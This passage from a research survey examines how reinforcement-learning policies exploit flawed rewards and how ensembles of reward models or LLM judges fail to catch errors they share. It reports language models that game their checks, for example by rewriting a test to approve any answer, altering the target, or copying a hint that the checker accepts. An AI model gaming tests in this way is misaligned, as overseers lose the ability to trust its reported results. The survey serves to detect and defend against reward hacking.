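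A policy may also move from one flaw to another. In six runs a second flaw took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. This also follows from comparing answers with one another. At the start, one judge accepted only about a fifth of the policy's answers, so a pattern it accepted more often could spread. Once "{" filled most of the answers, with an acceptance rate of 69 percent, only a pattern with a higher rate could gain on it. "Thought process:", at 86 percent, did so in both runs with this pair. It took hold at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other, and had replaced "{" in both by step 300. A designer who compared the two policies around step 100 might have seen them favour different tricks, but by the end they favoured the same one.

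### Runs from one starting model, and from several

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) tests this more directly, with five runs that differed only in seed. A small language model had to turn six digits into twelve by following given rules, but the automatic checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the model had seen demonstrations of both correct work and copying, and it gave correct answers 30.5 percent of the time and incorrect but accepted answers 39.1 percent of the time.

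After 20 rounds of training, incorrect but accepted answers had risen to an average of 97.2 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between seeds, and correct answers had fallen to 2.2 percent. With a second starting model and a different mix of demonstrations, incorrect but accepted answers averaged 98.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Policies that copy the same hint give the same answer, so a designer comparing the final policies would have found almost no disagreement.

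This reward was underspecified rather than reversed, since correct and copied answers both earned 1, yet all five runs went the same way. Moya and colleagues give two reasons for such drift. First, training reinforces each kind of accepted answer in proportion to how common it already is, and wrong answers made up 56 percent of accepted answers at the start. All five runs shared this starting mix, whatever their seeds, because they came from one model. Second, an update that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones can increase the likelihood of copying even more. In a simplified simulation, correctness improved throughout when wrong answers began as a tenth of accepted answers and declined throughout when they began as half.

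The researchers also prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because the record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, as with versions (a) and (b) of the grid. The proof concerns a single run, but the same reasoning should apply to twenty. Outside checks help. When the researchers checked about a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the model reached 95.2 percent correctness.

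Results vary more when the starting models differ. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and submit two files, one with the solution and one with the test that checks it, both of which they could edit. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two (Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B) learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the task. A designer who trained one policy from each model would have seen the policies disagree, whereas twenty runs of Qwen2.5-3B alone might all have cheated.

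The researchers then took models that had not cheated and trained them further on a stronger model's solutions, keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96 percent of problems when it always chose its most likely output. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, stayed close to zero. The results show one training curve per model, so some of the difference could be chance.

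Even models that cheated did so differently. When asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, Qwen2.5-3B changed the target to 175, which it could reach, while Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test to approve any answer. A designer comparing the two policies could notice this difference even though neither solved the problem. Only Qwen2.5-7B had received the extra training, which included examples of rewritten tests, and this probably explains the difference.

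### Disagreement may rise and then fade

Runs that exploit the same flaw may start doing so at different times. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs under 33 recipes. A recipe fixes the starting model, the order of the problems, and settings such as the learning rate. The models wrote programs, and in 305 of the runs they could tamper with the reward. The prompt mentioned a function, run_tests(), that would check the solution, but did not show it. A model could write its own version, and the scoring code would run it. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own. Tampering therefore earns the same as honest work on problems the model can solve, as in version (d) of the grid, but only tampering earns the extra 3 on problems it can't solve.

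Deng and colleagues define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Runs of the same recipe often had quite different onsets. For each of eight recipes, the researchers split ten runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to estimate that of the other. Over many such splits, the error averaged 23.5 percent and ranged from 0 to 44.5 percent across recipes. The recipe with no error had the lowest learning rate, and its runs may never have reached onset, in which case the researchers recorded the last training step instead. A simulator that they fitted to ten runs of a smaller model had a lower average error of 11.3 percent.

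Single runs vary more than medians of five runs. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, an average error of 23.5 percent corresponds to a standard deviation between runs of about 39 percent of the median.

None of these experiments tracked disagreement between runs during training, but their results suggest that it could rise and then fall. At first no run has found the flaw, and all behave alike. Later, some have found it and others haven't, so they disagree. If every run eventually exploits the flaw in the same way, the disagreement disappears. To estimate how strong this effect could be, suppose that runs are independent, that the median onset of hacking is step 100 with a standard deviation of 40 steps, and that each run counts as hacking from its onset until the end.

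| Training step | Runs that are hacking | Chance that two runs differ | Chance of a split among twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 4% | 37% |
| 60 | 16% | 27% | 97% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | Over 99% |
| 140 | 84% | 27% | 97% |
| 180 | 98% | 4% | 37% |
| 220 | 99.9% | 0.3% | 3% |

A designer with twenty runs would almost certainly see a split at any check between steps 60 and 140. At step 220, when nearly every run is hacking, the chance of seeing a split is only 3 percent.

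Training runs don't always converge. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating examples in a smaller training set from 5 to 20 percent. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80 percent of the time at every share, and more cheating examples only made it start sooner. But Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent with the smallest share and roughly half with the larger ones. Policies trained from differently prepared models could therefore keep disagreeing.

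Training may also stop before any run finds the flaw. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose four new problem orders, and hacking became dominant 96.6 percent later on average than with four ordinary orders. A designer who stopped early under such an order might see twenty policies that didn't hack the reward and conclude that it was sound, when a longer run would have exploited it.

### When to compare policies, and which ones

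If this pattern holds, a designer should save copies of each policy during training and compare the policies at intervals, not only at the end. The designer should also keep the lower-scoring runs, because while only some policies exploit a flaw, those that don't may score lower.

A split that appears and then fades does not prove that the reward is faulty, because runs that learn a correct method at different times would also disagree for a while and then agree. But the designer can use the split to identify when behaviour changed and which runs to compare. A person can then inspect answers from just before and just after the change, which is far less work than reviewing everything the policies do.

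As in the Minecraft case, adding starting models will probably help more than adding seeds, especially if the models come from other developers or had different earlier training. Varying the judge helps only if the judges make different mistakes. However, with such variety, policies may also differ for reasons unrelated to the reward. Pan and colleagues found that model size alone can change behaviour.

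Shared training data may lead separately trained policies to exploit the same flaw. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before the extra training, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated during the same reinforcement learning and solved about 78 percent of the problems honestly.

Repairing a flaw is also a reason to compare policies again. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited another flaw instead, starting only 10 steps later than the original exploit had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Their exposure score can warn of such a replacement before training starts, even when every run would exploit the same flaw. But it covers only patterns that someone has thought to test, while disagreement between policies can reveal an exploit that nobody had listed.

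## Do ensembles of reward models give a more reliable warning?

Policies trained on the same reward function often exploit the same flaw in it, so a designer may learn more by comparing several reward functions. This is possible when the reward is learned. Developers who can't write a formula for a good answer usually show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a network called a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual version, if the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A lead of 1 point corresponds to 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points to 88 percent.

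To build an ensemble, developers repeat this training several times on the same preferences, changing at least the random seed. Every member then scores each new answer. If the scores are far apart, the preferences probably did not determine how good such an answer is, and developers have reason to distrust the average score.

An ensemble of reward models shows a designer the different scores that the same preferences could have produced for a single behaviour, whereas comparing policies shows which behaviours score well under a single reward. Scoring an answer five times takes far less computation than training five policies, and the designer can do it while a policy is still training. But this works only for learned rewards. The CoastRunners score came from the game's own code, so five copies would always return the same number.

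Designers can combine the two checks by training a separate policy on each reward model. If the reward models disagree, the policies can then behave differently. But policies also differ because of their random seeds, so designers need several per reward model to tell the two causes apart.

Researchers have to put the reward models' scores on a common scale before comparing them, as with any two rewards, because adding 5 to a model's score for every answer to one prompt doesn't change any of the preferences the model predicts.

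### Early results

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether the spread in an ensemble's predictions identifies the cases that reward models get wrong. They copied a language model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, and trained each copy on a random half of a set of human choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

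In the first experiment, the researchers used the ensemble's spread to choose training comparisons. If a wide spread marks what the models have yet to learn, training on the comparisons with the widest spread should improve them the most. The researchers repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and added the one with the widest spread to the training data, until they had 4,096. Over five seeds, the resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on comparisons picked at random. A similar method had worked in most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games in an earlier study.

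In the second experiment, Gleave and Irving measured the link between spread and error. They trained one model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could calculate how wrong a new ensemble was on each comparison. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so spread explained only about 13 percent of the variation in error at best. They suspected the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They tested only one task and thought ensembles with thousands of members might do better.

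Coste, Anwar and colleagues had more success with a different use of ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Overoptimization happens when a policy's score from its reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges to measure true quality. They then trained five smaller reward models on its preferences for 46,000 prompts, varying only the random seed. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the preferences, because human labellers often disagree at about that rate.

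They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The table applies these rules to three invented answers.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest score | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 3 from all five | 3 | 3 | 3 |

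A policy rewarded with the mean would favour A over B, while a policy rewarded with either of the two cautious rules would favour B. If C is a bad answer that all five reward models overrate, none of the rules lowers its score.

Coste and colleagues first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Final quality was up to about 30 percent higher than with a single reward model, and up to about 75 percent higher when some preferences were reversed. The cautious rules showed no overoptimization in this test, but the mean did when some preferences were reversed. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

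Ensembles can also be designed to use less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single network with three output layers, each giving its own score. This design reduced overoptimization compared with an ordinary reward model. But the three scores depend on mostly the same weights, so they probably share more errors than scores from separate networks.

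### Different pretraining helps, up to a point

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human judgements instead of the model-generated preferences that Coste and colleagues used, and got more mixed results. They also tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds, then trained each into a reward model five times for each task. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that stay true to the source.

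On held-out preferences, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4 percent on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the 25 models diverged when the researchers used one of them to pick the best of many answers. Models with different pretraining scored the chosen answers much lower than the model that picked them did, while models with the same pretraining still tended to overrate those answers. Given 16 candidate answers, two models with different pretraining picked different winners more than half the time.

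Reinforcement learning widened these differences because each policy adapted to the reward model it was trained on. Comparing the resulting policies would therefore reveal some of the same disagreement as comparing the reward models.

Ensembles whose members had different pretraining also worked best as rewards. When the largest models chose Reddit summaries, a still larger reward model rated these ensembles' choices above the original policy's summaries 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3 percent for single reward models.

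Even so, Eisenstein and colleagues found five kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent, even when their members had different pretraining. Assistants trained on the ensemble gave about half their answers as lists, compared with only about 8 percent of answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Models trained to summarize accurately wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

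The researchers also trained a policy on each member separately. Three of the five policies wrote about half their answers as lists, so comparing the policies might have revealed that they differed in this habit. But all five came to write much longer summaries, which a designer could notice more easily by comparing the policies with the preference data than with one another.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the line between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. If longer summaries were slightly better in the training data, every member may extend that pattern to summaries longer than any in that data.

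### How shared errors escape the comparison

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) show mathematically why disagreement can fall as an ensemble becomes less reliable. Suppose J reward models score answers to a prompt on a common scale, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Across the answers a policy might give, the errors have mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ.

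The error of the mean score, ē, is the average of the J errors. Its variance is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

Disagreement, D, is the average squared distance between the individual scores and their mean. True quality is the same in every score, so it cancels, and D depends only on the errors. The average squared error of the members always equals the squared error of their mean plus D. On average, therefore, σ² = Var(ē) + E[D], which gives

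E[D] = σ² − Var(ē) = σ²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J

For a given σ², any error that does not appear as disagreement remains in the mean. The table shows this for four reward models with σ² = 1.

| Correlation between errors, ρ | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the mean | Effective number of reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 1.08 |
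| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation between the reward models' errors rises from 0.5 to 0.9, disagreement falls by four fifths while the error variance of the mean rises by almost half. A designer who relied on disagreement would think the scores had become more trustworthy.

If the errors of J reward models have pairwise correlation ρ, the mean of the J models is as accurate as the mean of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) models with unrelated errors. This effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ when ρ is positive, so with a correlation of 0.5, the mean of a thousand reward models is less accurate than the mean of two with unrelated errors.

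In practice the designer doesn't know σ² either. Four reward models have an expected disagreement of 0.375 if σ² = 0.5 and ρ = 0, and also if σ² = 5 and ρ = 0.9. The error variance of the mean is 0.125 in the first case and 4.625 in the second, 37 times as large.

Disagreement can also be harmless. If one of four otherwise identical reward models gives every answer to a prompt 2 points less than the others, disagreement is 0.75. But all four rank the answers in the same order, so the answer they all rank first also has the highest mean reward.

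Optimization makes the remaining error more harmful, because a search for high scores favours answers that the ensemble overrates. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a policy draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest mean score, that score exceeds the answer's true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the error variance of the mean score, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. The proof assumes that very large errors are no more common than under a bell curve. With K = 32, the limit is 2.08 when ρ = 0.5 and 2.53 when ρ = 0.9.

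### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that errors shared by all the reward models cannot be found from the scores alone, however cleverly they are analysed. Each score is the sum of an answer's true quality and the reward model's error. Let h be any quantity that varies between answers and averages zero. Adding h to the true quality of each answer and subtracting it from every reward model's error changes none of the scores, and therefore no statistic calculated from them.

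For example, suppose every reward model gives a list 2 points and a paragraph with the same content 1 point. The list may be better by a point, or the two may be equally good and every reward model overrates lists. The scores are the same in both cases, just as the robots' behaviour was in versions (a) and (b) of the grid.

The designer therefore needs an outside measure of quality, such as human review or an exact check of the answer. If that measure is noisy, its errors look like errors the reward models share. For example, when it rates an answer too low, every reward model appears to have rated it too high. With four reward models, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, an outside measure with an error variance of 1 would raise the apparent error variance of the mean from 0.625 to 1.625 and lower the apparent effective number from 1.6 to about 1.2.

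Two outside measures can solve this if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the reward models. The designer calculates the reward models' errors against each measure separately and keeps only what the two sets of errors have in common. Such measures are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as outside measures. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where a designer would most need outside measures.

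### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first checked their formulas on simulated errors, using 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of answers. The simulated averages all stayed within the predicted limits. This confirms the calculations but can't show that real errors behave the same way.

The researchers then tested reward models from three families. Four of them together were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes would look like errors shared by the four. With one answer generator, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overestimate of the chosen answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80. The loss of quality compared with the best available answer fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62. Since the researchers tried only one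 group of four, the improvement could partly reflect which reward models they chose.

A more careful experiment tested all 31 possible combinations of five reward models, from single models to the full set, on mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each combination chose one. On average, the full set picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single reward model did, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points.

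Penalising disagreement barely helped. Of 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among their 32 answers. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score gave a correct answer on 12 of those problems, and adding a penalty for disagreement raised this to 13. No rule for combining scores was clearly better than the mean. But the language model got only about 3 percent of its answers right, so the experiment had little power to distinguish the rules.

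Afrin and Shihab also used outside measures to derive a guarantee for the chosen answer. Calibrated on 80 pairs of answers, it was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs. Finally, they used disagreement to select training data for a policy, but with only three seeds they could not tell whether this helped. The trial therefore neither supports nor contradicts Gleave and Irving's negative result.

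### Lowering the reward where models disagree

Several recent methods lower the reward automatically when it seems uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that Coste and colleagues' three rules all follow from one formula. If an answer's possible rewards are r, its cautious reward is

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to 0 gives the lowest score. The first two terms of an expansion give an approximation, the mean minus variance/(2β). For answer A in the earlier table, with β = 1, the full formula gives −0.42 and the approximation gives 0. For answer C, on which all five reward models agree, every version gives 3. A designer can change β to make the combined score more or less cautious, but no value of β corrects an error that all the members share.

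*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a policy trained on the mean of n reward models, which a training process produces at random, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The paper proves that as n increases, the policy's true reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all the reward models the process could produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many reward models. If the reward models' errors cancel on average, the policy approaches the best one available under the penalty, but if they share a bias, it approaches the one that is best under the biased reward.

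A bias shared by every reward model can change a policy substantially without causing any disagreement. Under a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that 8 percent of the starting policy's answers are lists, that all answers are equally good, and that every reward model gives lists 1 extra point. The share of lists rises to 39 percent with λ = 0.5 and to 83 percent with λ = 0.25. Adding more reward models with the same bias changes neither figure, and their disagreement stays at zero.

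The theorem is also weaker in practice than the 1/√n rate suggests, because the gap includes a factor that can be very large. With rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the general upper bound on that factor is about 4.9 billion. The researchers ran no experiments with ensembles, so they did not measure how large the factor usually is.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains several networks to predict the future reward from each action in tasks such as moving around a grid or controlling a simulated robot. The method gives less weight to the reward where these networks disagree, or where three simulated annotators give different scores. It reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent.

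The argument for the method assumes that the reward is seriously wrong only where this uncertainty is high. That assumption fails when all the networks learn the same faulty reward well. After thousands of laps, networks trained on the CoastRunners score would all accurately predict that circling earns a lot of points, so they would agree. Human annotators could still disagree about whether circling was good, so their judgements might give a warning that the networks could not.

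Another approach is to penalise unusual answers instead of disagreement. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes subtracting a penalty from the score of each candidate answer before choosing one. The penalty is meant to be small for answers typical of the starting policy and large for others, so it could catch a strange answer that every reward model overrates. It would probably do less about lists, which were already fairly common before training, and it may also penalise answers that are unusual because they are better than most.

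### How many opinions does a panel of judges hold?

Developers also use general-purpose language models as judges, often from several companies in the hope that their mistakes will differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it.

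The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this number above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. If the judges' errors had been independent given each item's difficulty, the vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

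Disagreement among the judges still helped predict errors. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1 percent. On the other 681 pairs, the majority was wrong 36.9 percent of the time. A designer who reviewed those 681 pairs would find about 90 percent of the majority's mistakes, but would have to review two thirds of the data. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so clearer questions should need less review.

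Using judges from different companies helped little. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The effective number of independent judges was also about 2 when they chose the better of two answers, which is much closer to what a reward model does. By comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

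Larger surveys of language models also found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

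Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a more accurate Llama model's. The pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for accuracy, but they had no way to make a model less similar without also changing its abilities, so they could not prove that similarity was the cause.

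These results matter for reward models because a policy and its judges often come from similar language models. If they share an error, the policy may make it without any search for loopholes, and every judge may reward it. Newer models have since surpassed most of those studied. If errors have continued to become more alike as models improve, a panel of current models may be equivalent to even fewer independent judges than Kohli's panel was.

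Models can make the same mistake by following an ordinary convention. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on a wrong answer to six of 198 science questions, and four of these cases remained after the researchers excluded doubtful ones. On one chemistry question, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the expected answer was the same energy per gram, 11.44 kilojoules. Chemists usually report such energies per mole, so additional models with similar training would probably have given the same answer.

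Designers can sometimes detect part of a shared error without knowing the right answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs each claim with its complement, so that exactly one of the two can be true. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one mistake. This test found some shared error in most pairs of models. It gets around Afrin and Shihab's proof because the designer supplies the fact that the two claims can't both be true, which the scores alone do not contain.

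A similar test for reward models would present the same content as a list and as a paragraph. If the designer knows that the format shouldn't matter, a consistent preference for lists is evidence of a shared bias, even when all the reward models agree. But the designer has to think of testing lists first. The test with complements also misses the mistake when two models both accept a false claim and reject its true complement, because their answers are consistent.

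## How often does disagreement flag a sound policy?

Comparing policies misses the flaws they all share. It can also raise false alarms, because policies often differ even when nothing is wrong. If most alarms are false, a designer will waste time on them and may stop checking. The closest available measurements of the false alarm rate come from an easier task, in which researchers compared each new policy with one that people already trusted.

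### Nine faulty rewards

In 2022 Pan and colleagues studied what happens under a faulty reward as policies become more capable. They used four simulators: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, the Atari game Riverraid, and the blood glucose of a patient with diabetes. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each differing in a known way from an objective they could also measure, and trained networks of many sizes on each proxy. Depending on the simulator, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

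| Simulator | Fault in the proxy reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalised acceleration too little | No drop |
| Traffic | Penalised lane changes too little | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Rewarded average speed instead of short commutes | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Measured speed only near the merge | Sudden drop |
| COVID | Gave too little weight to health | No drop |
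| COVID | Ignored political cost | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Gave too little weight to smooth movement | No drop |
| Riverraid | Penalised shooting | No drop |
| Glucose | Counted health risk but not the cost of treatment | Drop, but not a sudden one |

In the best-known case, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a highway. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the trained policy sets the acceleration of the rest. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room, but the cars on the ramp never reached their destinations, so the average commute became much longer.

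Behavior changed abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition and point out that extending the trend from smaller networks could not have predicted it. Twenty small networks would probably all merge and twenty large ones would probably all stop, so a designer who compares policies would see disagreement only in a group that included both sizes.

Factors other than size also mattered. When the researchers let a traffic policy choose its acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. More COVID testing, which gave the policy better information, had a similar but weaker effect. In each setting, the policies would belong to the same high-reward set but differed on the true objective.

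Such trouble can arise even when the proxy is closely related to the objective. Pan and colleagues compared the two rewards over 30 runs of each policy and found that they usually had a strong positive correlation, even for policies that hacked the proxy. Among the cases they tested, only the merging task with average speed had a negative correlation.

Whether a policy counts as faulty can also depend on a debatable choice of objective. In the COVID simulator, larger networks tightened restrictions before hospitals began to fill, which kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low on average. The researchers count this as a failure because their true objective includes the political cost of restricting people who can see no reason for it. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would prefer the larger networks' policy.

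### Polynomaly

Because such changes are hard to predict, Pan and colleagues proposed detecting them and built a benchmark for this called Polynomaly. A detector receives one trusted policy and a collection of others, and must identify the problematic ones without seeing the true reward.

The researchers trained networks of different sizes on five of the faulty rewards. One researcher then compared the policies' true rewards and labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. The researchers left out the ambiguous ones. The trusted policy was always a small or medium-sized network, and in one task it had a single hidden layer of four units.

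The detectors measure how much an unknown policy's actions differ from the trusted policy's. Each detector runs the unknown policy several times and, at regular intervals, compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the situation the unknown policy has reached. Each traffic policy gets about 135 comparisons, based on five runs of 270 steps with a comparison every tenth step, and each COVID policy gets 6,400.

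One way to compare the probabilities is the Hellinger distance, which the researchers calculate as

½ Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the probabilities that the two policies give to an action, and the sum covers all actions. It is 0 when the policies choose identically and 1 when they have no action in common. If the trusted policy keeps the current restrictions with probability 0.9 and tightens them with probability 0.1, and the unknown policy does the reverse, the distance is 0.4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence serves the same purpose, but uses the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two policies from their midpoint. The detector then reduces all the comparisons to one score, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The higher the score, the more suspicious the policy.

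The researchers judged the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. A perfect detector gets 100 percent, and guessing gets 50 percent.

| Task | Problematic policies | Acceptable policies | AUROC, mean Jensen–Shannon | AUROC, mean Hellinger | AUROC, range of Hellinger |
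|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 | 3 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 | 7 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute | 7 | 16 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 | 3 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 | 7 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

No detector did well everywhere. The mean distances were best at the bottleneck, where a highway narrows from four lanes to one, but hardly better than guessing when cars stop on the ramp. In the COVID task, the range did far better than either mean. This may be because the problematic policies differed from the trusted one mainly at a few moments, such as when they tightened restrictions early, and averaging over 200 days would dilute those differences. A designer without the labels would not have known which detector to choose.

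### What 74 policies can show

The five tasks contain 74 policies, 38 problematic and 36 acceptable. That is a small sample for estimating error rates, and each task has even fewer. AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one problematic and one acceptable policy, that a detector puts in the right order. The first task has only 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs, so a detector that scored 81.0 percent ordered 17 of them correctly, one more than a detector that scored 76.2 percent.

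A detector that assigned scores at random would get at least 17 of the 21 pairs right about 9 percent of the time. It would match the best bottleneck result about 3 percent of the time and the best COVID result about 1 percent. These last two results are therefore unlikely to be luck, though testing three detectors on five tasks makes a lucky result somewhere more likely.

The false positive rate is even less certain. With three acceptable policies, as in the first task and the bottleneck task, the measured rate can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. Even if a detector flagged none of the three, its true rate could be as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If it flagged none of the 36 acceptable policies in the whole benchmark, the upper limit would be 8 percent.

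Pan and colleagues also report an F1 score for each detector. This combines precision, the share of flagged policies that are problematic, with recall, the share of problematic policies that the detector flags. If TP is the number of problematic policies flagged, FP the number of acceptable policies flagged and FN the number of problematic policies missed, then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The reported score is the highest F1 that any threshold gives, so it assumes that someone chose the threshold using the labels. It can be high simply because most policies are problematic. In the first task, flagging all ten policies gives seven true positives, three false positives and no false negatives, so F1 is 14/17, or 0.824. All three detectors also score 0.824 on that task. Across the whole benchmark, five of the fifteen reported scores equal the F1 from flagging every policy.

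One can also work backwards from the best F1 score in each task to the false alarms behind it.

| Task | F1 from flagging everything | Best reported F1 | Acceptable policies wrongly flagged at that F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 0.824 | 0.824 | 3 of 3 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 0.720 | 0.818 | 4 of 7 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute | 0.467 | 0.842 | No whole number fits |
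| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.857 | 0.900 | 2 of 3 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 0.632 | 0.923 | 1 of 7 |

The bottleneck task has the highest AUROC in the benchmark, but at its best F1 score the detector catches all nine problematic policies and wrongly flags two of the three acceptable ones. The detector looks usable only on the COVID task, and that result is based on 13 policies.

Some of the F1 scores are inconsistent with the other figures. With seven problematic policies among 23, no combination of hits and false alarms gives an F1 of 0.842, or the 0.646 reported for the mean Hellinger distance on the same task. In the first task, an AUROC of 81.0 percent means that only four pairs are in the wrong order, so some threshold must give an F1 of at least 0.857, but the reported score is 0.824. The researchers may have calculated the two measures on slightly different data. The AUROC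 figures are probably safer to use, because they all correspond to whole numbers of pairs.

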